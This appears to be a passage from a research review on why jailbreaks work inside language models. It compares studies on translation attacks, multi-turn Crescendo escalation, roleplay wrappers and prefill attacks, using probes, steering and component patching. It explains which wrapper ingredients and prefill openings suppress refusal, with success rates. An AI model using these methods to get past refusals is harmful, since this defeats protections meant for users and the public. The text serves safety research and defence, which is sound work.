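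*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended that work to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in Qwen2.5-14B. The silhouette score measures separation and is close to 1 for compact, well-separated groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones.

| Language | Harmful requests not refused | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
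| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |

The model refuses least in the languages where harmful and harmless requests are least separated, which seems to favour a loss of harm recognition. But a low silhouette score is compatible with a high AUC. If harmful and harmless requests differ by one unit along the harmfulness direction and vary by ten units in topic and phrasing, the two groups overlap heavily overall but can still be separated along that direction. Ivanova may therefore be describing the same situation as Aziz and colleagues with a different statistic. A direct comparison would need AUCs for Bashkir and Tajik, two languages that Aziz and colleagues did not test.

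Restoring refusal also worked less well in Bashkir and Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction cut the share of requests the model did not refuse from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. If the only thing missing were a refusal signal like the English one, adding it should have worked about as well as in Belarusian. The model may represent refusal differently in Bashkir and Tajik, or understand them too poorly for the direction to have its usual effect.

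### Attacks spread over several turns

In a multi-turn attack, the harmful request may never appear in a single message. Crescendo, for example, starts with a harmless question and escalates gradually, referring back to the model's answers. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues studied Crescendo in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), using Llama 3 8B and a version with circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts the model's representations of harmful content. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time on the original model and 54.2% of the time on the version with circuit breakers.

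They then examined five successful conversations they had conducted by hand. For each one, they gave the model the same final answer with different amounts of the preceding conversation and classified every token of the answer as harmful or benign. Because the answer did not change, any difference in classification had to come from the context. The classifiers were small neural networks trained on answers to single requests, where they were more than 99% accurate.

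As Bullwinkel and colleagues included more of the conversation, the classifiers labelled fewer of the answer's tokens harmful. Most of the drop usually came with the first added turn. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content, the share of tokens labelled harmful rose. Turning the whole conversation into a single user message made almost no difference, so the effect seems to depend on what the conversation contains rather than on who appears to have written it. Hiding the model's earlier answers raised the harmful share in some conversations but had little effect in others.

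Bullwinkel and colleagues propose that Crescendo keeps the model in a benign region of its representation space from one turn to the next, which would be harm recognition suppression. They acknowledge that their classifiers may be picking up some other difference between single requests and long conversations. Testing the classifiers on harmless conversations of the same length would help check this. The classifier readings come from an answer the model had already given, so they do not directly show what it represented when it decided to comply.

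Husieva and Alvarez studied user messages and concluded the opposite, that the multi-turn attacks they tested do not succeed by suppressing the representation of harm. They generated attacks with Crescendo and two other multi-turn methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, and read the hidden state at the last token of each user message. For comparison, they generated benign conversations from harmless goals on matching topics. Attack and benign conversations became easier to separate in later turns, particularly in the middle and late layers.

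The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. As they point out, later messages are often more explicit, so separation should increase even if the model represents each message as less harmful than the equivalent plain request. An AUC shows whether attacks score above benign conversations, but not whether they score as high as a direct request would. The direction that gave the best separation also came from the final turns of attack conversations. Directions from different attack methods had only low to moderate cos similarity with each other, which suggests that this direction includes features of the attack method.

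The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The harm signal could be lower than for a direct request, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' results suggest, and still distinguish an attack from a harmless conversation. Both studies find that measurements based on single requests transfer poorly to long conversations. They differ on the effect of compressing the conversation into a single message, which barely changed the readings from the answer but generally reduced separation at the end of the user's message. The position of the reading may explain this difference too, since the model can draw on the harmful text itself once it is writing the answer.

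### Comparing the measurements

The main studies differ in so many respects that their verdicts are hard to compare directly.

| Study | Attacks | Models | Token and layer | Source of the direction or probe | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | One adversarial suffix | Qwen 1.8B | Last prompt token | Harmful minus harmless requests, selected for effect on refusal | Refusal signal falls; no separate measure of harm |
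| Zhao and colleagues | Suffixes, persuasion, templates | Llama and Qwen chat models | t_inst for harm, t_post-inst for refusal | Clusters of refused harmful and accepted harmless requests | Refusal falls; harm survives in some prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nine, including templates, Base64 and Zulu | Mistral, Vicuna, Llama 2 and 3 | Last prompt token, one chosen layer | Main direction of differences between random pairs | Harm recognised but overridden |
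| Ball and colleagues | 26 types | Vicuna, Qwen1.5, MPT, Llama | Last instruction token, middle layer | Harmful requests minus lightly edited harmless versions | Harm reduced in most models |
| He and colleagues | Seven, including PAIR, suffixes and code | Llama 2 and 3, Vicuna | Last prompt token, every layer | Probes trained on harmful requests and harmless versions | Code and nested fiction look harmless; PAIR looks harmful in late layers |
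| Chua and colleagues | DAN, PAIR, CodeAttack | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | t_inst for harm, t_post-inst for refusal; layer 27 in Llama | AdvBench minus UltraChat | A different pattern for each attack in Llama |
| Aziz and colleagues | Translation | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3.1-8B | Final token; layers 15, 20 and 10 respectively | Harmful minus harmless requests in ten high-resource languages | Harm reduced but still separable |
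| Ivanova | Translation | Qwen2.5-14B | Fourth token from the end, layer 30 | Harmful and harmless clusters in each language | Poor separation in Bashkir and Tajik |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Crescendo | Llama 3 8B, original and hardened | Answer tokens; layers 31 and 20 | Classifiers trained on answers to single requests | Harm reading falls as turns accumulate |
| Husieva and Alvarez | Three multi-turn methods | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B | t_inst, eight layers | Harmful minus benign goals, alone and in conversations | Harm more separable in later turns |

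Comparisons within a study are the safest evidence that attacks differ, since the measurement stays the same. Chua and colleagues and He and colleagues use different models, tokens and directions, but both find that attacks that hide the request in code lie close to harmless prompts. Both also find at least one attack that keeps a strong signal of harm or refusal. These results are hard to reconcile with a single mechanism for all jailbreaks.

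Some of the other disagreements seem to come from differences in what the studies measured. Ball and colleagues found that persona attacks lowered the harm signal in Vicuna 13B, whereas Chua and colleagues describe DAN as leaving it intact in Llama-3.1-8B. Both descriptions could be accurate even for the same model, because a score can fall and still be high. Studies may disagree about PAIR because they measured different signals. For translation and multi-turn attacks, the conclusion depends on whether a study measures the level of the harm signal or how well it separates harmful from harmless prompts.

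The request's position in the prompt is harder to rule out as a cause, because it varies with the attack. A persona prompt usually ends with the harmful question, so t_inst is part of the request itself. In a code attack, as in Ball and colleagues' writing-task attacks, t_inst falls in the wrapper. The attacks that seem to erase the harm signal are often those where it is measured furthest from the harmful words. If the signal is strong at the request and fades by the end of the wrapper, the model did recognise the harm, and the attack kept that information from reaching the tokens where refusal forms.

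For persona and writing-task attacks, a researcher could test this by reading the model's activations at the last word of the harmful question as well as at the end of the prompt. Moving the question to the start or end of the same wrapper would separate the effect of distance from the effect of framing. Code and cipher attacks often leave no intact question, so the best available test for them is the control that uses harmless requests in the same disguise, with activations read at every position in the prompt.

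## How can roleplay stop recognised harm from causing refusal?

A roleplay prompt usually leaves the harmful question intact inside a persona and a story. This let Chowdhury and colleagues read the hidden states at the question itself and swap in a harmless question to see what the story contributes.

They wrote four roleplay wrappers, each with a persona, a scenario that contains the request, and a suffix that sets the task and the form of the answer. They took harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, another standard collection, and hand-wrote a harmless counterpart for each, keeping the topic, grammar and kind of output requested. They presented every request once on its own and once inside each wrapper. Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to between 79% and 100% of the wrapped harmful requests, depending on the model and the wrapper.

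The internal measurements cover only the harmful requests that a model refused without a wrapper. These requests form a reversed group, which the model stopped refusing once the wrapper was added, and a retained group, which it still refused. Each comparison between the groups uses a single wrapper, so the framing alone cannot explain a difference between them.

### Harmfulness retention and refusal transfer

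Chowdhury and colleagues read the models at two places: the tokens of the request, and the post-instruction tokens, which open the answer. At each place and layer, they averaged over the tokens and took the difference of means between harmful requests and their harmless counterparts. If r is this contrast for plain requests and d is the contrast for wrapped ones, the score is

score = (d · r) / |r|²

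The score is 1 if the wrapper leaves the contrast unchanged and 0 if the contrast has no component left in its original direction. Suppose r is (2, 0) at both the request and the start of the answer, so |r|² is 4. If d is (1.8, 0.3) at the request, then d · r is 3.6 and the score is 0.9. If d is (0.4, 1.0) at the start of the answer, then d · r is 0.8 and the score is 0.2. The second d is more than half as long as r, but most of it is perpendicular to r, and the score does not measure that part.

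Harmfulness retention is the score at the request, and refusal transfer is the score at the start of the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues call high retention with low transfer "safety-relay attenuation". The table gives averages over the wrappers and the last quarter of each model's layers. A later version of the paper added Qwen3-14B, which has no retained group because it never kept refusing.

| Model | Benchmark | Retention, reversed group | Retention, retained group | Transfer, reversed group | Transfer, retained group |
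|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 0.803 | 0.834 | 0.141 | 0.297 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 0.851 | 0.853 | 0.253 | 0.403 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AdvBench | 0.802 | 0.739 | 0.114 | 0.263 |
| Gemma 2 9B | HarmBench | 0.827 | 0.766 | 0.165 | 0.349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvBench | 0.746 | 0.735 | 0.094 | 0.303 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | 0.794 | 0.756 | 0.180 | 0.358 |
| Qwen3-14B | AdvBench | 0.756 | – | 0.067 | – |
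| Qwen3-14B | HarmBench | 0.876 | – | 0.091 | – |

Retention is high whether or not the model keeps refusing, differing by at most 0.063 between the two groups. Transfer is 0.149 to 0.209 lower in every reversed group.

However, transfer is also low for requests that the model still refuses. In Llama on AdvBench, it falls from 1 to 0.297 for these requests, and is only 0.156 lower for those where refusal fails. Most of the loss therefore occurs even when the model still refuses. Refusal may need only a fraction of the usual contrast, or a long wrapper may dilute information about the request by the time the model reaches the answer.

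The score equals the length of d relative to r, multiplied by the cosine between them, so a drop in either factor can lower it. In Llama's reversed group on AdvBench, the wrapped contrast at the request was 0.991 times as long as the plain one, with a cosine of 0.809. At the start of the answer, it was 0.287 times as long, with a cosine of 0.470. Relative length differed more consistently between the reversed and retained groups than the cosine did. It was lower in the reversed group in all 20 settings that had both groups, while the cosine was lower in only 13.

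Some retained groups are tiny. In one check, Llama refused only two of 333 AdvBench requests under one wrapper. Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the comparison with a reference contrast from separate requests, excluding wrappers with fewer than 5, 10 or 20 retained requests. The gap in transfer remained at every minimum, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. But with a minimum of ten, only two wrappers remained for Llama and Qwen2.5, and one for Gemma.

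Another problem is that Gemma's groups probably leave out many requests that it refused. The screening used to form the groups labelled 52.7% of plain AdvBench requests as refused, whereas a language model judge later labelled 98.8% of a smaller set as refused. A difference this large probably comes mostly from the labelling.

The same pattern appeared in a larger model and with automatically generated roleplay prompts. In Llama-3.1-70B, one wrapper raised the rate of harmful answers from 2.5% to 34.2%. On requests where it turned a refusal into a harmful answer, retention was 0.741 and transfer was 0.067. The automatically generated prompts succeeded on 46% to 62% of requests in the three smaller models, with retentions of at least 0.876 and transfers below 0.09.

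### Does high retention mean that the model recognises the harm?

Low transfer in the reversed group is expected under either explanation, because r at the start of the answer includes the difference between refusing and answering. That difference disappears once a wrapper makes the model answer both requests.

Low transfer does count against one form of refusal suppression, in which a compliance signal outweighs an intact refusal signal. If the wrapper added the same push towards compliance to harmful and harmless requests, that push would cancel out in d, and the intact refusal signal would keep transfer near 1. In these roleplay prompts, the refusal signal seems to have weakened.

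The argument that recognition stays intact relies on high retention, which is easier to get than it seems. A harmful request and its counterpart use different words, so their hidden states differ even before the model has processed whether either is harmful, and the wrapper keeps those words. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the wrapper's suffix, like an adversarial suffix, cannot affect the request before it, so only the persona and the opening of the scenario could have lowered retention.

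A useful control would be to measure retention for a contrast between two harmless topics, such as cooking and gardening. If that were also about 0.8, the figures in the table would be poor evidence that the model recognises harm.

The scores are also group averages, so a retention of 0.8 could mean either that every request kept 80% of its contrast or that four in five requests kept all of it and the fifth lost it entirely. In the second case, harm recognition suppression might explain a fifth of the successes. Scores for individual requests would distinguish the two cases.

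Other kinds of measurement provide some evidence that recognition stays intact. Chua and colleagues found a high harm score in Llama-3.1-8B under a persona attack. Qin, Lian and colleagues report in *Knowing-but-Doing* that models mention the risk in their written reasoning during roleplay and then comply.

### Why a weak part can matter in combination

To find out which parts of the wrapper matter, Chowdhury and colleagues tested every combination of persona, scenario and suffix. Averaged over the three original models, 13.9% of the harmful requests got a harmful answer without a wrapper. Each part alone added only 3.7 to 12.5 percentage points. The scenario and suffix together raised the figure to 65.8%, compared with the roughly 32% expected if their separate effects simply added up. The complete wrapper raised it to 80.2%.

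A threshold would produce this pattern. Suppose that a model refuses whenever its refusal signal is at least 5, that a plain harmful request gives a signal of 8, and that each part of the wrapper lowers it by 2. With any one part, the signal is 6 and the model still refuses, but with any two it is 4 and the model answers. A part can therefore have no visible effect alone but change the outcome when added to another, even though it lowers the signal by the same amount in both cases.

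The threshold also predicts that once the persona is in place, either the scenario or the suffix is enough, so adding the other changes nothing. The results from four models fit this prediction. When there was no persona, the combined effect of the scenario and suffix was 35.0 points larger than the sum of their separate effects, and when there was one, it was 9.2 points smaller.

The threshold is only one possible interpretation, and Chowdhury and colleagues do not propose it. The signs of the two interactions are also less certain than they appear from the averages, because 9,302 of the 58,496 labelled responses were marked as uncertain. If those labels and the neutral ones were wrong in the least favourable way, either sign could flip. Adding either the scenario or the suffix to the other would still produce a gain in that case, but a smaller one.

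If a model refuses only when its refusal signal passes a threshold, one ingredient of a jailbreak can weaken the signal without ending the refusal. Testing each ingredient separately and counting refusals will miss such ingredients, but measuring the signal would catch them.

### Adding back the missing contrast

Chowdhury and colleagues then tested whether the weakened contrast at the answer's start affects refusal. They repaired the contrast by adding the missing part, r − d, to the hidden states of wrapped harmful requests. In the example, r − d is (2, 0) − (0.4, 1.0) = (1.6, −1.0), and adding it once restores the contrast to (2, 0).

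With the best setting for each wrapper, the repair made Llama refuse every request. Refusal rates ranged from 71% to 100% in Qwen2.5 and from 76% to 100% in Gemma. In Qwen3, the repair raised the refusal rate on AdvBench requests by about 100 percentage points under two wrappers but by only 0.2 points under a third. In the reverse test, Chowdhury and colleagues gave the models plain harmful requests and subtracted each hidden state's component along r. This eliminated up to 96.8% of the refusals.

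Both tests did more than restore or remove a signal. The best repairs added between 1.5 and 3 times the missing contrast, so they don't show whether restoring the usual level would have been enough. The subtractions in the three original models used strengths of 2 to 3. At a strength of 2, subtracting the component turns a score of 6.6 into −6.6, which reverses the signal.

The researchers also picked the best layers and strengths on the same requests that had defined the directions. They treat these results as a way to find promising layers, and an earlier version of the paper includes a stricter test on separate requests. For that test, they took the requests that a model had refused without the wrapper but answered harmfully with it, and split them in half. On one half, they measured how the contrast at the start of the answer differed between the complete wrapper and a rearranged version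 with the request at the end. Subtracting this difference on the other half raised the refusal rate from 0.6% to 78.6%, while random vectors of the same length changed it by about one percentage point.

The effect depended on position, as the same subtraction at the last five tokens of the request raised refusals by only 1.8 points. But a direction taken from the start of the answer may have no particular meaning at the request, so this small increase doesn't show that the harm signal there was already intact.

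### Is the repaired signal recognition or refusal?

A follow-up split the subtraction into a part along the plain contrast r at the answer's start and a part perpendicular to it. The full subtraction raised refusals by 42.5 points. The part along r alone raised them by 38.3 points, and the perpendicular part alone by only 4.5. An edit of the same length as the full subtraction, but entirely along r, raised them by 66.6 points.

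The edit therefore works mostly by restoring the difference between plain requests the model refuses and plain requests it answers. Since r at that position contains refusal as well as harm, the edit may just restore the refusal signal, which would work whether jailbreaks suppress harm recognition or refusal.

Subtracting the complete-wrapper difference also raised refusals of wrapped harmless requests, by 57.2 points in Llama, 39.1 in Gemma and 24.4 in Qwen2.5. If this edit repaired only the link from recognised harm to refusal, it should not have affected harmless requests. Much of its effect is therefore to make the models refuse more, whatever the request.

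In the later version, Chowdhury and colleagues isolated the parts of the wrapper and moved the hidden states towards their average when a given part was absent. With the suffix present and no persona, removing the scenario's effect this way cut harmful answers by 13.2 to 71.7 points across the four models. Gemma had the largest cut, but its refusals of harmless requests rose by 87.4 points. The effect also varied by layer. Under one wrapper, the edit cut Llama's harmful answers by 31.0 points at layer 12 and 91.1 points at layer 13.

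### Attention heads and perceptrons in Llama

The most selective intervention replaced the outputs of individual components in Llama-3.1-8B. Chowdhury and colleagues copied the outputs of chosen components at the start of the model's answer to a prompt without the scenario, then pasted them into the run on the matching prompt with the scenario. They did the same for the suffix. They chose the components using 32 requests and tested them on 258 others, all from AdvBench and with the same wrapper. The changes below are in percentage points.

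| Components replaced | Source of the outputs | Change in harmful answers | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three selected heads, layer 15 | Prompt without scenario | −56.2 | +62.8 |
| Two random groups of three heads, layer 15 | Prompt without scenario | +0.4 and +16.3 | −0.4 and −18.6 |
| Multilayer perceptron, layer 10 | Prompt without suffix | −33.3 | +39.1 |
| Three selected heads, layer 12 | Prompt without suffix | −29.5 | +35.3 |
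| Two random groups of three heads, layer 12 | Prompt without suffix | +14.3 and +4.3 | −15.9 and −2.3 |

None of the random groups in the main comparison produced a similar drop, so replacing just any three heads is not enough. An earlier random group for the scenario did cut harmful answers by 37.2 points, but it included one of the selected heads, and the main comparison leaves it out. That head also had the strongest effect when replaced alone, so it may account for much of the group's effect.

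Replacing the scenario heads changed refusals of harmless requests by no more than 0.4 points, so it is better evidence for a relay than the repair, which also increased refusals of harmless requests. The heads' outputs must depend on something that differs between harmful and harmless requests and that the scenario alters. This could be recognised harm or a refusal that earlier layers have already started to form.

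Even before any replacement, the judge rated only 14.3% of the answers to the harmless requests as useful and labelled 31.4% as harmful compliance. Chowdhury and colleagues cannot tell whether the wrapper caused the model to give harmful answers to harmless requests or the judge mislabelled the answers. If the judge was wrong, the rates of harmful answers to the harmful requests may be inflated too, so the rise in refusals is the more reliable measure.

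One hypothesis about the components was that the scenario heads respond to whether the prompt asks the model to carry out an activity or only to analyse it. Copying the heads' outputs from prompts that ask for the activity into prompts that ask for analysis cut harmful answers by 44 to 59 points. But copying between two wordings of the same analysis task also changed the rate of harmful answers, down by 12.5 points in one case and up by 25.0 in another. The heads are therefore sensitive to the instruction, but they don't cleanly separate requests to carry out an activity from requests to analyse it.

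A second experiment tested whether the perceptron in layer 10 acts through the selected heads in layer 12. Replacing the perceptron's output cut the rate of harmful answers by 40.6 percentage points on 32 requests. If this effect passed through those heads, restoring their original outputs should have weakened it. The effect stayed at 40.6 points, while restoring the original outputs of a random group of heads reduced it to 34.4.

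"Relay" therefore names a pattern of measurements, and nobody has traced the connection it describes. A more direct experiment would run the model on the wrapped prompt but give the selected heads the request's hidden states from the plain prompt. If the model refused again, that would mean roleplay disrupts the link from the request to those heads.

### The role of the persona

The persona had the smallest effect of the three parts when added alone, and moving the hidden states towards their average for prompts without the persona changed little except in Gemma. This seems to conflict with *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which found that persona can strongly influence jailbreaks. The study recorded the hidden states of three larger models playing 275 characters, and subtracted the average over these roles from the average for the default assistant to get a direction.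 Steering along this direction changed how often persona-based jailbreaks succeeded, and keeping the hidden states within a normal range along it made the models more resistant.

The choice of personas may explain the difference. Lu and colleagues found that roles such as analyst and consultant are close to the default assistant, while bards, ghosts and tricksters are far from it. The personas in the four wrappers are mostly analysts and other professionals, so they may barely move a model from its usual character. Lu and colleagues do not separate harm recognition from refusal, so their result fits either explanation.

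*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) finds that in language models that are not transformers, a roleplay wrapper adds a persona direction that points partly away from refusal, with a cosine of −0.30 in one model. Strengthening refusal alone brought the attack success rate to 38.0%, removing the persona direction alone left it at 79.5%, and doing both lowered it to 17.5%. Roleplay in those models therefore seems to add a separate signal as well as leaving refusal too weak. In the transformers tested, the persona direction was aligned with refusal, so roleplay may not work this way in Llama, Gemma or Qwen.

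## Why does starting the model's answer for it prevent refusal?

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer, usually a short phrase of acceptance, and the model continues from there. The prefill comes after the request, unlike a roleplay persona, which comes before the request and so can change how the model represents it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can prefill its answers. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) obtained harmful answers from all 50 open-weight models they tested, and larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones.

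### What a prefill cannot change

Like an adversarial suffix, a prefill cannot affect the hidden states of earlier tokens. For a prefill, those tokens include both the request and the post-instruction tokens. The hidden states at t_inst and t_post-inst are therefore the same with or without the prefill, and so is a harm probe's score at either position. This half of the case for refusal suppression follows from the architecture and does not depend on experimental results.

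The attack also leaves the refusal signal unchanged at t_post-inst, the last token before the answer. At that token, a model that is about to refuse already gives a high probability to a refusing word. The attacker discards that prediction and supplies different words. An explanation of the attack has to show why the model doesn't refuse a few words later, when it is choosing its own words again.

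Kwon's July 2026 study, the most detailed attempt to answer this question, tested AdvBench requests with and without a short prefill that accepts the request. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every request without the prefill but only 3% with it. The requests it answered averaged 0.975 on the harm probe, which runs from 0 to 1. Results were similar in three other small models and in one with 14 billion parameters.

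| Model | Harm score of harmful requests answered under prefill | Harm score of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.975 | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.981 | 0.048 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.958 | 0.044 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.907 | 0.122 |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 0.96 | – |

Because Qwen2.5-1.5B answered almost everything, its score of 0.975 is almost inevitably close to the average for all the plain harmful requests. The scores do rule out the possibility that the prefill works only on requests the model already represented as borderline. Phi-3-medium is more informative because it refused 15% of the requests, and the 34 out of 40 that it answered still scored 0.96. Kwon also checked that the probe was not just responding to alarming words.

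Kwon identified refusals by searching for set phrases, so an evasive answer without one of those phrases would count as compliance. To see how often this happened, Kwon read a sample of 50 answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Of the 48 that the search had not marked as refusals, 45 were substantively harmful.

### When the harm signal still matters

A weaker prefill, which acknowledges the request without agreeing to it, gave a more even split. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29. It was more likely to refuse requests with stronger harm signals (AUC 0.63 to 0.72), and this relationship held after Kwon controlled for request length and the number of alarming words.

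The size of this effect is uncertain because there were only 70 requests. But we would expect such an effect if recognising harm makes the model more likely to refuse while the prefill makes it more likely to continue. When the prefill's influence is weak, differences in recognised harm can decide whether the model refuses. The model usually answers even the most harmful requests when the attacker writes a clear acceptance.

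Kwon also looked for a direction that separated the refused requests from the answered ones in this experiment. The best single direction reached an AUC of 0.727, while a probe that could combine many directions reached about 0.85. The difference-of-means direction was almost at right angles to the harm direction, with a cosine of 0.06, and adding it under the full-strength prefill restored refusal for at most 7% of requests. The decision to refuse seems to be spread over many directions, at least in this model.

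### Adding harm back to the answer

Kwon, an independent researcher, ran the causal tests described below mostly on Qwen2.5-1.5B and repeated some on Phi-3-mini. In the first test, Kwon added the harm direction to the hidden states of the prefill and the words after it, but not to those of the request. Doing this at layer 12 raised refusals to 48%.

Adding random directions of the same length raised the refusal rate to 14% on average (the 24 directions ranged from 0% to 60%), so part of the effect comes from disturbing the model. When Kwon computed the harm direction from one set of requests and tested it on another, the refusal rate was 42% with the harm direction and 13% with random ones. Adding the harm direction also made the model refuse 12% of harmless requests. A stronger harm signal in the answer can therefore cause refusal, but not reliably.

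Replacing the entire hidden state at the start of the answer with the average state for harmful requests raised refusals to nearly 100%, but so did replacing it with the average state for harmless requests. Overwriting the whole state evidently breaks the continuation whatever the replacement contains, so the first result doesn't show that the prefill had removed a signal and the experiment had restored it.

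The 48% does not establish that the harm signal had been missing from the answer, and neither do Kwon's measurements along the harm direction. The score at the start of the answer was 2.80 without a prefill and 0.22 with one, but it fell further, to −0.82, when Kwon opened the answer with an unrelated cheerful phrase instead. The score at that position depends heavily on which words are there, so a low value is poor evidence that the model no longer represents the harm.

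### Why the first few words matter most

Kwon then added the harm direction to different parts of the answer. The window covered the prefill and the first 18 tokens the model wrote, 22 tokens in total. Adding the direction to the first half restored refusal for 42% of requests, about as many as adding it to the whole window (41%). Adding it to the second half restored it for only 6%, even at twice the strength.

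Restoring refusal required changing the prefill's own tokens. When Kwon changed only the words that the model wrote, refusals rose to 3% at most. The result also depended on the prefill's wording. The same change restored refusal for 86% of requests when the prefill was a one-word acceptance, but for at most 12% when it was a long opening that promised detailed instructions.

In another experiment, Kwon averaged the model's hidden states over the early part of the answer, once when the model refused plain requests and once when it complied under the prefill, then added the difference to the attacked model to restore the refusal state. On 100 requests not used to compute the difference, this raised refusals to 74%, while a random vector of the same length left them at 0%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. Results were similar on Phi-3-mini, which refused 69% of requests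 with the difference added and 2% with the random vector.

The transplant is the most effective of Kwon's selective interventions but also the hardest to interpret. Kwon recorded the refusing states while the model was writing a refusal, so the difference includes the representation of refusing words as well as any judgement about harm. Adding it may work largely by making the model continue as if it had already begun to refuse.

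### Suppression or ordinary continuation?

A prefill could keep the model from refusing in two ways. It could activate something that stops recognised harm from leading to refusal. Or there may be no such block, and the model may simply continue the text in front of it, as it learned to do in pretraining.

Kwon stopped the first few generated tokens from attending to the prefill. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of answers with harmful instructions fell from 51% to 18%. As a control, Kwon removed the same amount of attention from other parts of the prompt. Refusals were then 1%, and harmful instructions were 50%. Blocking attention later in the answer had almost no effect. The first few tokens therefore depend on the prefill in particular, though the model still did not refuse most of the attacked requests. This may be partly because the intervention comes too late to change the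 first generated token, which the model predicts from the last token of the prefill.

That result fits both accounts, because blocking attention to the prefill would also restore refusal if the prefill had been suppressing it. Kwon therefore repeated the experiment on base models, which have no trained refusal to suppress.

| Base model | Harmful content under prefill | After blocking attention to the prefill | After blocking equal attention elsewhere |
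|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 30% | 66% |

The base models depended on the prefill in much the same way as the chat model. Kwon concludes that the prefill works mainly because the model continues it as it would any other text. When the chat model loses access to the prefill, it often refuses, whereas the base model's text gets worse.

The control makes a safety-specific block unnecessary for explaining most of the effect, but it doesn't prove that chat models lack one. Both could operate in the same model. Kwon looked for a trace of safety training by measuring where the probability went when the compliant continuation became less likely:

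share = rise in probability of refusing words / fall in probability of the compliant continuation

The share was 0.24 in the chat model and 0.03 in the base model, so safety training adds some tendency to refuse. Kwon acknowledges that this measure cannot distinguish a refusal that the prefill was actively suppressing from one that becomes the most likely alternative once compliance is less likely.

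A simpler experiment also supports ordinary continuation. Kwon kept the harmful requests but opened the answer with an acceptance that promised a poem. The model almost never refused, yet none of its answers contained harmful instructions, compared with 47% under the usual prefill. If an accepting phrase merely switched off refusal, the model should have gone on to answer the harmful request, but it followed the opening instead.

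The attention result did not fully hold in a larger chat model. Qwen2.5-7B still refused 24% of requests under the prefill, and blocking attention to the prefill left the refusal rate about the same, at 20%. The blocking did eliminate harmful instructions, which appeared in 16% of answers under the prefill alone. Models thus seem to differ in what they write instead of the harmful continuation, and nobody has run these tests on a model of frontier size.

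### Are particular attention heads responsible?

Kwon switched off each of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B in turn, and doing so never reduced refusals of plain harmful requests. By contrast, switching off just one of the safety or continuation heads that Deng and colleagues found in Llama-2-7B-Chat changed how often their attack, which is closely related to prefill, succeeded.

The findings may be compatible despite the different models and methods. A model probably refuses a plain harmful request by a wide margin, so losing one attention head makes no visible difference. When an attack succeeds on only some requests, others must be close to the threshold between refusal and compliance, where a single head can determine the outcome.

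The safety heads also had different functions in the two models that Deng and colleagues studied. Switching them off in Llama-2-7B-Chat cut the share of harmful requests that the model identified as harmful from 89.0% to 51.5%. In Qwen2.5-7B, doing so did not change this share, and the heads seemed to support refusal instead. So in Llama 2, some of the components that compete with continuation also support harm recognition. A prefill cannot change their outputs on the request's tokens, but it can still outweigh their contribution while the model generates the answer.

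### Safety training and the first few tokens

The idea that refusal depends on an answer's opening is older than Kwon's experiments. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave the same harmful answers to chat models and the base models they came from, and measured how much the two versions' predictions differed at each token. The differences were largest over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

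The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(whole answer) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

Suppose that safety training reduces the probability of a harmful opening from 0.5 to 0.001 but leaves the probability of completing the answer after that opening at 0.9. The probability of the whole answer is then 0.0009, and the model looks safe in ordinary tests. A prefill supplies the opening, so the probability of getting the rest is 0.9.

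Starting a model's answer with a refusal can also make it refuse. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had not been trained to refuse, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests. When Qi and colleagues started its answer with a refusing phrase, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The model continued the refusal, much as a chat model continues to comply when its answer starts with an accepting phrase.

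Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this effect of training in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. In standard fine-tuning, each token produces a correction roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01, the correction is large. The base model can predict much of the rest of the refusal once it has begun, so later words produce smaller corrections. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for two common training methods, assuming that later tokens become almost certain.

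Real models meet that assumption only loosely. In the base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, for both refusals and harmful answers, but levelled off at around 0.5. At that level the correction is still about half its maximum. The argument therefore explains why training should favour the first tokens, but probably doesn't explain the whole imbalance. Another cause, according to Qi and colleagues, is that training data rarely includes an answer that begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal.

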